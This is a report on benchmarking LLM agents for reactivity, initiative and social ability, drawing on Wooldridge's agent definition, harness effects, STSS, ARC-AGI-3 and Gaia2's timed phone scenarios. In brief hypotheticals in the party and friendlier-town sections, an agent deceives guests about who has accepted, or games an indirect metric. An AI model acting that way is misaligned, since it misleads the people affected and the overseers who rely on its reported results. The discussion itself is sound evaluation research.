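# Testing whether language-model agents react, take initiative and work with others

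## Agents, benchmarks and the three properties

An LLM agent is a computer system in which a large language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text, repeatedly observes a situation, decides what to do and acts through tools such as a web browser, a calendar or a command line. Computer scientists wrote about software agents long before language models could run them, and much of the discussion still relies on a definition from 1995. By that definition, an agent works without constant supervision, responds in time when its surroundings change (reactivity), takes the initiative towards its goals (pro-activeness), and deals with other agents and with people (social ability). These last three properties show only in what an agent does over time, so measuring them takes a different kind of test from the written exams that researchers first set for language models.

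### The model and its harness

A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs software, called the harness or scaffold, to turn that text into action. Suppose someone asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment. The harness sends the model the request and plain-language descriptions of the available tools, such as a calendar and an email account. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which writes the next call. The loop stops when the model writes a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) explains that such agents are more flexible than their predecessors and harder to predict because the model chooses tools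 based on their descriptions and the context, rather than following a choice programmed in advance.

The agent's environment is everything it can observe or change, including apps, people and other agents. The model receives only the part of the environment that the harness passes on, and it computes nothing between calls. If an email arrives between calls, the agent will respond only if the harness calls the model to handle it or the model happens to check the inbox later.

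### Benchmarks and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare systems. Each task has a goal, an environment and a rule for scoring the result. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which records every message and tool call, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. If an agent says it has booked a flight, that statement is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Scoring rules can be wrong. In one flight-booking task, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but the test counted the attempt as a failure.

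The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because a language model's output varies between runs. The most commonly reported figure, pass@1, is the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single attempt, which leaves out much about its reliability. If an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Anthropic recommends measuring the chance of success on every attempt for agents that serve customers, because customers expect them to work every time.

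Chance also affects the headline score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for an agent to fix, using three models and two harnesses. Pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen, so a reported gain of two or three points may be noise. Hardware also affects scores. Engineers at Anthropic measured a six-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

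Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, solved 68% of a set of software tasks in one harness and 34% in another. Some such gaps may occur because a harness is poorly connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) mentions a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. In that paper's own experiments, on the task set large enough to put a bound on the harness's effect, two harnesses running the same model scored within five points of each other in eight of twelve comparisons.

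The choice of model usually affects scores more than the choice of harness. In the SWE-agent harness, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the later Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. Across many benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. But an average is a poor guide to a particular pairing, and *SciWorkBench* (2026), which tests agents on scientific work, found no harness that was consistently better across models. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a result that names only the model is incomplete.

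### The classic definition

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, surveyed a field that could not agree on what its central word meant, and they worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term. They proposed a deliberately modest definition, the "weak notion" of agency, on which an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without the direct intervention of humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
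- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly humans, through some kind of communication language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in a timely fashion to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it does not only respond to its environment but takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

Some AI researchers preferred a stronger notion of agency, which also describes agents in terms of knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. The weak notion concerns only behaviour, which a tester can observe without first determining what happens inside the machine.

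The survey opens with imagined scenes from the future. In one, a digital assistant interrupts its owner when an email arrives with news that a conference has accepted the owner's paper, then starts looking into travel without being asked. The interruption shows reactivity, and the travel search shows pro-activeness. In another scene, the assistant confers with other people's assistants and returns with a technical report its owner will want, which takes social ability.

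Four years later, in the 1999 textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge divided the definition in two. A plain agent is a computer system that sits in some environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. An *intelligent* agent is capable of "flexible autonomous action", where flexible means reactive, pro-active and socially able. Each of the three abilities now carries the same condition, that agents use it "in order to satisfy their design objectives". An agent that answers every notification within a second is therefore not reactive if the notifications have nothing to do with its job, and unrequested work that serves no objective is not pro-active. So a tester has to know what the agent is for before scoring anything. Wooldridge adds that the hard part is balancing reaction against the steady pursuit of a goal, and that social ability has to mean more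 than exchanging data, since other parties have their own agendas.

Two examples from the chapter show why autonomy alone is too weak a test. A thermostat senses whether a room is too cold and switches the heating on or off. Xbiff, a Unix program, monitors incoming mail and changes an icon when there are unread messages. Both run without help, so they are autonomous, and Wooldridge counts them as agents, though not as intelligent ones. If somebody leaves the door open, the thermostat keeps the heating on, because it has no other way to warm the room and cannot ask anyone to shut the door. It is arguably reactive, since it responds promptly to a change that bears on its purpose, but it shows no initiative and does not interact with others.

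*A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) uses a stricter definition of an agent, which excludes thermostats and mail notifiers because neither is flexible. It says the strength of the idea comes from combining all the properties in a single piece of software. The two texts differ mainly over whether to call the simple devices agents, since both treat them as inflexible.

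### Kinds of environment

Whether an agent can display these properties depends on its environment. Wooldridge uses a classification of environments from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, and three of its distinctions matter a great deal for tests.

An environment is accessible if the agent can obtain complete, accurate and up-to-date information about its state. The physical world and the internet are inaccessible in this sense. A static environment changes only when the agent acts, while a dynamic one is also changed by processes outside the agent's control. In an episodic environment, each task is independent of the others. Sorting mail is the standard example, because how a system handles one letter doesn't affect the next.

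An agent that tidies a folder of files nobody else can open works in an accessible, static environment. If the same agent manages a team's shared inbox for a month, it cannot see what colleagues agreed in person, messages arrive while it is working, and a promise it made in the first week still binds it in the third. The inbox gives the agent events to react to, reasons to prepare ahead and people to deal with. The folder offers very little of this, however capable the agent is.

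*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), a position paper co-written by Wooldridge, reviews about 110 papers on benchmarks and evaluation for groups of LLM agents. Most of the environments were only partly observable, which is realistic, but most were also deterministic, meaning that every action has a single guaranteed effect. The paper also identifies only 22 works from 2022 to 2025 that explicitly modelled or discussed agents acting asynchronously, each at its own pace instead of in turn.

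### From software agents to language models

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* that a language model could serve as an agent's "brain", and they considered the four properties in turn. For autonomy, they cited Auto-GPT, an early harness that could plan and carry out a task when given only the task and a set of tools. For reactivity, they cited models that take in images and sound as well as text, and that act through tools or robot bodies. They also noted that having to write out a thought or a tool call before acting slows the model's response. For pro-activeness, they cited models' ability to reason, break a task into parts and revise a plan when circumstances change. For social ability, they cited models' use of natural language, which lets them talk to each other and to people in terms that people can follow.

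In their example of the whole loop, a person asks whether it will rain. The perception module turns the question into a form the model can use, the brain reasons from the current weather and online reports, and the action module answers and hands over an umbrella. The person asked only about the rain, so handing over the umbrella shows a little initiative.

Much of this evidence concerns abilities that the three properties draw on, not the properties themselves. A model that plans well after someone tells it to think step by step has not taken the initiative, and a model that talks fluently may still negotiate poorly. La Malfa and colleagues accept that LLM agents are reactive and pro-active but deny that they are natively social, because developers mostly train each model alone to answer users, not to work with or against other models. Bădică and colleagues are more guarded and grant "a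 degree" of pro-activeness, especially where the harness adds a planning module. The 2023 survey is dated on reactivity. According to *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), current models can handle several sub-tasks at once and react to new input without special training, in settings that include system monitoring and video games. They do not always outperform models trained for one such job.

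### A rival list

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026), a survey, sorts the methods for evaluating agents under five dimensions rather than these three properties. The dimensions are environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which is the ability to keep memory, context and intent consistent over time. Neither social ability nor timely response has its own dimension. Collaboration is one metric within goal-directed behaviour, calculated as a plain average of ratings, so three joint sessions rated 4, 4 and 5 out of 5 yield 4.33. Initiative, which the survey calls "volition", is in the same dimension and is scored from 0, for a system that acts only when prompted, to 4, for one that keeps up self-directed activity across different contexts.

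The five dimensions come from *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025), which also sets minimum requirements for calling a system an agent. The system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep a representation of the environment's state from one interaction to the next. These requirements exclude basic chatbots and would also exclude the thermostat.

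The lists differ partly because they have different purposes. The 1995 properties grew out of research on many systems working together. Wooldridge (2026) recalls in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* that the field's original image was a team of experts solving a problem too hard for any one of them. Lassiter and Bent want a common way to compare systems. Their inclusion of learning is also contestable, since Wooldridge had observed that learning is unimportant or even undesirable in some applications. They quote definitions from companies that sell agents, too. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own processes and use of tools. Neither definition mentions other agents or a timely response. The choice of properties matters for testing because an agent could do well on most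 of the five dimensions without ever having to persuade someone who wanted something different.

### Why questions and answers are not enough

A question-and-answer test cannot reveal reactivity, pro-activeness or social ability, because it only gives the model a question, collects an answer and compares it with a key. In such a test, the model acts as what Wooldridge calls a functional system, which takes an input *x* and returns some function *f*(*x*) of it, as a compiler does with source code. The model is in the same position as MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections that Jennings and colleagues contrast with agents. MYCIN received information through a user, gave advice to a user, and had no direct contact with any environment.

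Nothing in the test changes between the question and the answer, so the agent has no events to notice and no deadline to meet. Answering doesn't show initiative, because the question requests it. The only other party is an examiner who wants only the answer, so the agent has nobody to persuade or bargain with.

An exam might include a question about what an assistant should do when a meeting is moved at short notice. A good answer would show that the model can describe how a reactive agent behaves, but whoever wrote the question has already picked out the one change that matters and signalled that it calls for a response. An agent at work has to find the message about the meeting among two hundred others, while it is busy with something else, and before the meeting starts.

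## What makes a goal high-level

A high-level goal is a desired outcome stated without the steps that lead to it, and often without all the criteria for success. If a tester wants to see whether an agent finds an important message by itself, the instructions can't mention that message. The tester can instead give the agent only a high-level goal.

### What the goal leaves out

A request can leave out three kinds of thing, and it can leave out any one of them without the others:

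- Steps. "Get five people to the café at seven on Friday" fixes the result exactly but leaves the method open.
- Criteria of success. "Keep adjusting the colours on this flyer until it looks inviting" fixes the method, but the agent has to judge when the flyer is good enough.
- Information. "Book Maria the cheapest train to her sister's wedding" has an obvious method and a clear test of success, but the agent must find out the date and the town, which may be in an old email or only in Maria's head.

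The more a goal leaves open, the higher its level. The level also depends on who receives the goal. "Hold a party" is a high-level goal for most people, but less so for a professional organiser who already has a checklist of the steps.

A task can be long or difficult without being high-level. Renaming ten thousand files by a fixed rule takes many actions, but the rule specifies every one of them. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude, which Faisal (2026) mentions in *ARC Prize 2026*, solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics. But mathematicians had agreed since the nineteenth century on what they wanted proved, so only the steps of the proof remained to be found.

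An ambiguous instruction has several possible meanings, and the person who gave it usually had one in mind. If someone who knows two Toms says "invite Tom", asking which one they mean resolves the ambiguity, and the rest is routine. "Make the town friendlier" is different because the person may never have decided what they mean by "friendlier". Asking them may help, but if they haven't decided, part of the work is deciding what would make the town friendlier.

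### From an invitation to a friendlier town

Suppose a café owner tells an agent, "Send this invitation to these five people." The agent has to read the text and the addresses, and notice if a message bounces. It has almost nothing to plan and nobody to coordinate with, because the replies go to the owner. A grader can check the whole job by confirming that the agent sent exactly five messages, with the right text and to the right recipients.

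If the owner says "hold a party" instead, the agent has to find out who is around and when both they and the café are free, and later it has to notice cancellations. It must choose a date, a guest list and food, and do things in a workable order, since it may have to withdraw any invitation it sends before booking the room. It also has to agree times with people, find helpers and remind guests. A grader can still count how many people were in the café at the right hour, but can't tell from the headcount whether they enjoyed themselves, or whether the agent got them there by falsely telling each guest that all the others had accepted. Someone also has to decide how many guests make a party, for example five. If the tester gives the agent that number, the goal becomes slightly less high-level, because the agent no longer has to work out that criterion itself.

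The goal "make the town friendlier" leaves nearly everything open. The agent first has to learn how people treat each other now, which it can't find out with any single tool, and decide what would count as an improvement. It could then plan a party, put a bench outside the shop, or talk privately with two families who stopped speaking years ago. The work could take months, and it involves residents who never asked for it, some of whom like the town as it is. A grader could count conversations between people who did not previously talk, or survey the residents before and after. Both measure friendliness only indirectly, and the agent could raise the count by telling everyone to greet strangers. The town might also have become friendlier without the agent. A tester can check this in a simulation by running the same months again without the agent, but can't do so in a real town.

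Testers have given agents the goal of raising money for charity in the real world. This goal is between the party and the friendlier town in how high-level it is, because anyone can count the total, but the agent is left to choose the charity and the method. With a higher-level goal, the agent has to work out more for itself, and graders can check less of the result exactly.

### The argument for broad goals

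The case for testing agents this way has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A detailed instruction already contains the initiative, because whoever wrote it noticed what was needed and chose what to do.
2. A broad goal leaves that part out.
3. So if an agent reaches a broad goal, the agent supplied the initiative.

The first premise is sound if it is about what a test can show. An agent can still take initiative when given a detailed instruction. For example, an agent told to send five invitations might notice that the café is closed on the date they give. But if it sends them correctly, the tester doesn't learn whether it would have thought of inviting anyone.

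The second premise depends on the whole set-up, not only on the wording of the goal. A tester who writes "hold a party" and then provides tools for booking a room, inviting guests and ordering food has put much of the plan into the list of tools, and the harness can add more. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) counts the harness as part of the agent, so on that view anything the harness contributes is the agent's own. But if an engineer wrote a party plan into the harness, the engineer took the initiative. A harness that preserves the model's own notes helps in a different way, because the model still has to come up with the ideas.

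Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is too strong. The agent may have succeeded by luck, or by repeating a routine from its training data, which surely included many party checklists. People rely on routines too, so using one doesn't rule out initiative, but it makes a success less informative until something happens that the routine doesn't cover. Memorisation can also affect tests designed to prevent it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think attempting a puzzle from one of the foundation's earlier reasoning tests. The puzzles use coloured grids, but the prompt gave the model only numbers and never named the test. The model's reasoning still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as the public version of the test does. The foundation concluded that its puzzles were well represented in the training data.

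Failure is also hard to interpret. An agent may decide to book the café, choose the right evening and then fail because it puts the date in the wrong format. A tester could distinguish this from a failure to work out what to do by giving the same agent the same job twice, once in detail and once as a broad goal. An agent that fails both times may be unable to use the tools. If it passes the detailed version and repeatedly fails the broad one, it is struggling with something the broad goal left out.

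### The Valentine's Day party

*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) describes a simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters. GPT-3.5, then a current OpenAI model, ran the characters inside a harness that stored each character's memories, retrieved the relevant ones and had the model plan each day. The researchers gave one character, the café owner Isabella Rodriguez, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe from five to seven in the evening, but did not script what followed.

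Isabella spent the day before the party inviting friends and customers, and a regular named Maria helped decorate. Maria then asked Klaus, a character she secretly liked, to come with her. By the end of two simulated days, 13 of the 25 characters knew about the party. Isabella had invited 12 of them, and five came. Three of the seven who stayed away told the researchers they had other commitments, and one of these was a painter preparing for a show. The other four said they were interested, but they had made no plan to go.

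The researchers supplied the idea for the party, the place and the time, so the characters did not choose the goal. But they worked out steps that nobody had given them, and they spread news of the party through their own conversations. It is hard to say how well they did, because nobody had set a target for attendance in advance. Four characters were interested but stayed at home, which shows why a test should record where characters go as well as what they say.

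### Counting the guests

*Towards Objectively Benchmarking Social Intelligence for Language Agents at Action Level* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) turned parties like Isabella's into a scored test. Its benchmark, STSS (Social Tasks in Sandbox Simulation), runs in the same simulated town. At the start of each run, one character receives a social task that the other 10 to 12 characters don't know about. Afterwards a program reads the log of everyone's locations and actions, and filters the actions by keyword so that a character who merely walks past the café doesn't count as a guest.

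The benchmark has 30 task templates of five types. The table gives the scores, out of 1, of GPT-4 (2023), first in the original Smallville harness and then with an added planning module.

| Task type (templates) | What is fixed | What the program measures | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with planning module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public activity, such as a party (10) | Time and place | Guests at the right place and time, as a share of the number expected | 0.590 | 0.759 |
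| Online activity (5) | Time | Participants, as a share of the number expected | 0.614 | 0.686 |
| Asking for help, such as having library books delivered (5) | Places | Share of the sub-tasks that helpers carry out | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Appointment (5) | The other person | Whether both act at the same time and place, with half marks if the places differ | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| Inviting companions (5) | Place | Companions who join the organiser there, as a share of the number expected | 0.000 | 0.200 |
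| All tasks (30) | | | 0.399 | 0.550 |

The lowest scores came from the two task types where the agent had to negotiate a time with others. Each type except public activities has only five tasks, and Wang and colleagues did not repeat the simulations because a full evaluation cost around $300. The fall from 0.600 to 0.500 on asking for help equals half a task, so it means little.

The planning module makes the model write a general plan and then specific reminders for its daily schedule and conversations. Without the module, Isabella invited Tom to a party "at the cafe tomorrow", while with it she named Hobbs Cafe and seven o'clock and suggested that Tom bring friends. The older GPT-3.5 with the module scored 0.431, slightly above GPT-4 without it. The model wrote these plans itself, but only because the harness required it to.

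Success in conversation did not reliably lead to success in the simulation. In a separate set of 325 conversations, GPT-4 with the planning module conveyed or agreed everything necessary 81.2% of the time, but it scored only 0.550 in the full simulation. In one task, a character named Wolfgang persuaded several friends to exercise with him in the park at six the next morning, but most of them slept until seven, so the program recorded a failure. A better organiser might have asked when his friends usually got up. The friends ran on GPT-3.5 whichever model was organising, so an agent's score depended partly on whether a weaker model did what it had agreed to do.

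The STSS version of the party is also a lower-level goal than "hold a party". Isabella's instructions gave the café, the date and the hour, set a target of five guests and added "the more people the better". They left the steps and some of the information open, but made clear what would count as success.

### ARC-AGI-3: when the agent has to discover the goal

In *ARC-AGI-3*, released in March 2026, the agent has to find out what counts as success. The benchmark has 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game has several levels, and the first serves as a tutorial. The official prompt begins: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It then explains how to submit a move, but not what winning involves. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026)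 describes a game in which small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player has to work this out by clicking and watching.

To keep players from relying on routine, the designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make each game different from existing games and from the others in the set. They also limited the role of luck by aiming for random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on the tutorial levels, which a random player may occasionally win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them completed at first sight.

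The score depends on how few actions the agent needs. If a typical successful human completes a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above the human level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Uncompleted levels score zero, and later levels count for more. This scoring penalises blind searching, which can otherwise solve many levels. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that needed no training and systematically mapped the states of each game. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in a preview version, well ahead of agents built on the leading language models at the time.

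At the launch, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 attempts by two slightly later models and describes how they failed. Often a model identified what a key did but never used that in a plan. The models also mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and followed memorised routines that hurt their play. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. It kept a version of that assumption on the second level, where it no longer worked, and never recovered. A single win can therefore be weak evidence that an agent has found the goal, which is a good reason to give later levels more weight.

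The official harness also caused some of the early failures. OpenAI found that it discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its standard settings exclude provider-specific features to keep comparisons fair. In September, ARC Prize began reporting two results, one with its standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and one with a "provider adapter" that uses the developer's memory features.

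The newest scores are far above those at launch. ARC Prize's results page, with entries up to November 20, 2026, lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, the first perfect score, and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%. The standard harness still produces lower scores, as the figures from ARC Prize and Faisal show:

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
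| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores near 100% are good evidence that the models worked out the goals themselves, because the adapter preserves a model's own reasoning and contains no strategy for the games. By contrast, a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra with the adapter also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which blind searching could hardly achieve. Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. The foundation had warned that developers could generate look-alike games in bulk and train on them, and the scores don't show whether anyone did.

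Smaller systems built for the purpose can also do well. In the 2026 ARC Prize competition, which ran without internet access on limited hardware, the winning ARC-AGI-3 entry scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, built on an open model, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its agents tried short batches of moves and kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the ideas they had ruled out. The designer built in this habit of testing and recording ideas, so the score reflects the designer's ingenuity as well as the model's ability. For this reason, the foundation's official leaderboard excludes harnesses built for the games.

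ARC-AGI-3 can give an exact score for a goal that the agent has to discover, because its designers chose a winning condition for every level and then hid it. A goal such as making a town friendlier has no such condition. The games also wait for the player's next move and contain nobody to persuade, so they don't test timely response or negotiation. ARC Prize notes that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

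## Reactivity: responding in time to a changing environment

To react to a change, an agent has to notice it, judge whether it matters to the goal, and act while a response is still useful. Suppose a colleague emails at noon to move a two o'clock meeting to one o'clock. The agent might never read the email, might read it but treat it as unimportant, or might understand it but not warn its owner until 1:15, after the meeting has started.

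How quickly an agent must respond depends on the task. A warning at 12:50 may be nearly as useful as one at 12:05, but an auction bid is useless a second after the auction closes. A tester therefore has to know how long a response stays useful before calling it late.

Most agent benchmarks cannot test whether an agent responds too late, because their environments, like the games in ARC-AGI-3, don't change until the agent acts. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls such environments synchronous. An asynchronous, or real-time, environment keeps changing while the agent reasons. If the agent reads the environment's state at time *t* and takes Δ*t* to decide, it acts on the environment as it is at *t* + Δ*t*. A synchronous test treats Δ*t* as zero, so a model can get the same score whether it thinks for a second or an hour.

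A synchronous test can still check whether an agent notices changes and judges them well. In Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, time advances only when the agent acts, and news such as customers' purchases arrives in a batch each simulated morning. An agent can overlook or misjudge something in the batch, but cannot read it too late. A tester could make every action take a fixed number of simulated minutes, which would penalise an agent for taking many steps but not for thinking too long before each one.

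### Gaia2's simulated phone

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta whose clock keeps running while the model thinks. The benchmark uses Agents Research Environments, a simulation platform that Meta introduced in *ARE* (2025).

The environment imitates a smartphone with twelve apps, including email, chats, a calendar, shopping and cabs, which together offer the agent 101 tools. Some tools only read information, while others change something, for example by sending a message. The phone has ten versions, each filled with the invented data of a different owner, such as a retired French physics professor. Each version holds 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, so an agent cannot simply read everything before it starts.

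Anything that happens on the phone is an event. A scenario's designer can schedule an event for a fixed time, such as a friend's message one minute after the start, or for a set time after another event. Conditional events occur only if something else is true. For example, the simulation can cancel a ride only if the agent has booked one.

The agent learns about events through notifications, which the harness adds to the model's input before each step. On the lowest setting, the agent receives only its user's messages. The default setting also notifies it of new emails and messages, changes that other people make to the calendar, and cancelled orders and rides. The highest setting notifies it of everything. The agent can always check the inbox itself, but on the default setting it rarely has to. Gaia2's standard results therefore measure how well an agent judges events and acts on them more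 than whether it notices them.

The simulated clock advances while the model generates text. If the model takes 40 seconds to choose an action, a message scheduled for 20 seconds in arrives on time, but the model receives it only at its next step. The agent can also call a tool that waits for a set time or until the next notification. While it waits, the simulation skips from event to event, so a scenario that spans hours can run in minutes. The clock stops when the agent reports to its user and restarts with the user's next message or a new event.

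In one example, the user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother and forward it to the father as soon as it arrives. The agent asks her in a chat and looks for the answer there, but she replies by email. A reactive agent notices the email notification, stops searching the chats and forwards the password.

People wrote the 800 core scenarios, 160 for each of five capabilities:

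- Execution: making a series of changes, such as updating the ages of many contacts.
- Search: finding a fact that is spread across several apps.
- Ambiguity: recognising that a request is impossible, contradictory or open to several readings.
- Adaptability: revising a plan after something changes.
- Time: acting at the right moment.

Meta made the other 320 scenarios by altering 160 of the core scenarios in two ways. One version of each adds disruptions (Noise), and the other replaces the apps with other agents (Agent2Agent). An automatic verifier compares the agent's changes to the phone with a reference solution, and the agent either passes or fails.

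### Ordering a cab with a slow agent

In one Time scenario, the user asks the agent to message the colleagues they are meeting that day and ask who will order the cab. If nobody answers within three minutes, the agent should order one itself. The verifier accepts a timed action from 5 seconds before it is due until 25 seconds after.

Suppose there is only one colleague, the agent needs 90 seconds for each step, and the three minutes start when it sends the message. The order is due at 3:00 and the agent has until 3:25. The obvious plan fails badly:

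| Time | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Sends the message |
| 1:30 | Calls the tool that waits, and asks for three minutes |
| 4:30 | The wait ends without a reply, and the agent starts its next step |
| 6:00 | Orders the cab, three minutes late |

An agent that accounts for its own delay can do better by checking for replies at 1:30 and starting the next step at once, so that the order goes through at exactly 3:00. But the decision to order is then based only on the replies it had received by 1:30. If the colleague writes at 2:00 to say that a cab is already on its way, the agent orders a second one.

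An agent that takes 90 seconds per step can't solve this by waiting a little longer before starting the order. It has to start by 1:55 to finish by 3:25, so it will miss any reply that arrives after 1:55. Only an agent that needs no more than 25 seconds per step can wait the full three minutes, take every reply into account and still order in time.

The problem gets worse with more colleagues. Gaia2's standard harness allows one tool call per step, so three messages would go out over three minutes. The agent also has to check the calendar first to find out whom the user is meeting. Annotators had to make Time scenarios solvable within five minutes, which is enough for only three 90-second steps.

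### How the 2025 models scored

Froger and colleagues ran every model in the same harness, normally three times per scenario. For seven of the models, the table shows the percentage of scenarios passed in a single attempt. The words in brackets after GPT-5 indicate how much OpenAI's model reasons before it acts. The overall score also includes Agent2Agent.

| Model (2025) | Overall | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Noise | Time |
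|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 42.1 | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 35.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking | 37.8 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 31.2 | 8.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.8 | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 27.7 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 34.6 | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 28.3 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8 | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 20.4 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 20.1 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 18.8 | 0.8 |
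| GPT-5 (minimal) | 18.2 | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 13.1 | 5.2 |

In the Adaptability scenarios, the changes result from something the agent did earlier. For example, the agent arranges for the user to view a property with a friend called Kaida, and Kaida replies that she would prefer another property or another time. The scenarios also include misleading events that resemble the relevant one. However, the user's request says in advance what the agent may do if Kaida suggests a change, and a notification announces her reply. The scores therefore mostly measure whether the agent recognises the right event and revises the plan correctly. Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking and GPT-5 (high) were effectively tied at the top, since the 1.7-point gap between them is smaller than the standard error of either score.

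Ambiguity scenarios have less to do with change, because the problem the agent has to spot exists from the start. For example, a user might ask for an hour of yoga at six every evening when the calendar already has something at that time. The user also asks the agent to report such problems. Even so, GPT-5 (high) passed only about half of these scenarios and Claude 4 Sonnet about a quarter. Models tended to act on the first interpretation that seemed to work.

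In the Noise scenarios, tools fail at random 10% of the time, their descriptions can change, and about ten irrelevant events occur every minute. Froger and colleagues also tested Claude 4 Sonnet at different noise levels. It passed 31.2% of the scenarios without noise, 35.0% with low noise, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% with high noise. The same model scored 27.7% at the default level in the main experiment, so only the drop at the highest level is convincing. Tool failures and irrelevant events increased together, so it is hard to tell whether the agent was distracted or its tools were too unreliable.

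In some Time scenarios the agent must act at a set moment, and in others it must watch for a trigger, such as running shoes coming into stock in the right size. Some require a single action and others a repeated one, such as deleting, for two minutes, every new email that mentions Black Friday. GPT-5 (high), the best model overall, failed all 160 Time scenarios in all three runs. As GPT-5 did more reasoning, its Execution score rose from 31.9% to 52.7% and then 69.2%, while its Time score fell from 5.2% to 2.3% and then zero. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that scored only 7.4% overall, scored 5.8% on Time.

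To measure how much of this was due to slowness, Meta's researchers repeated the Time scenarios in an "instant" mode, in which every action takes one simulated second however long the model thinks. GPT-5 (high)'s score rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%. So GPT-5 (high) could work out what to do in about a third of the scenarios, but with normal timing it was too slow to complete any of them.

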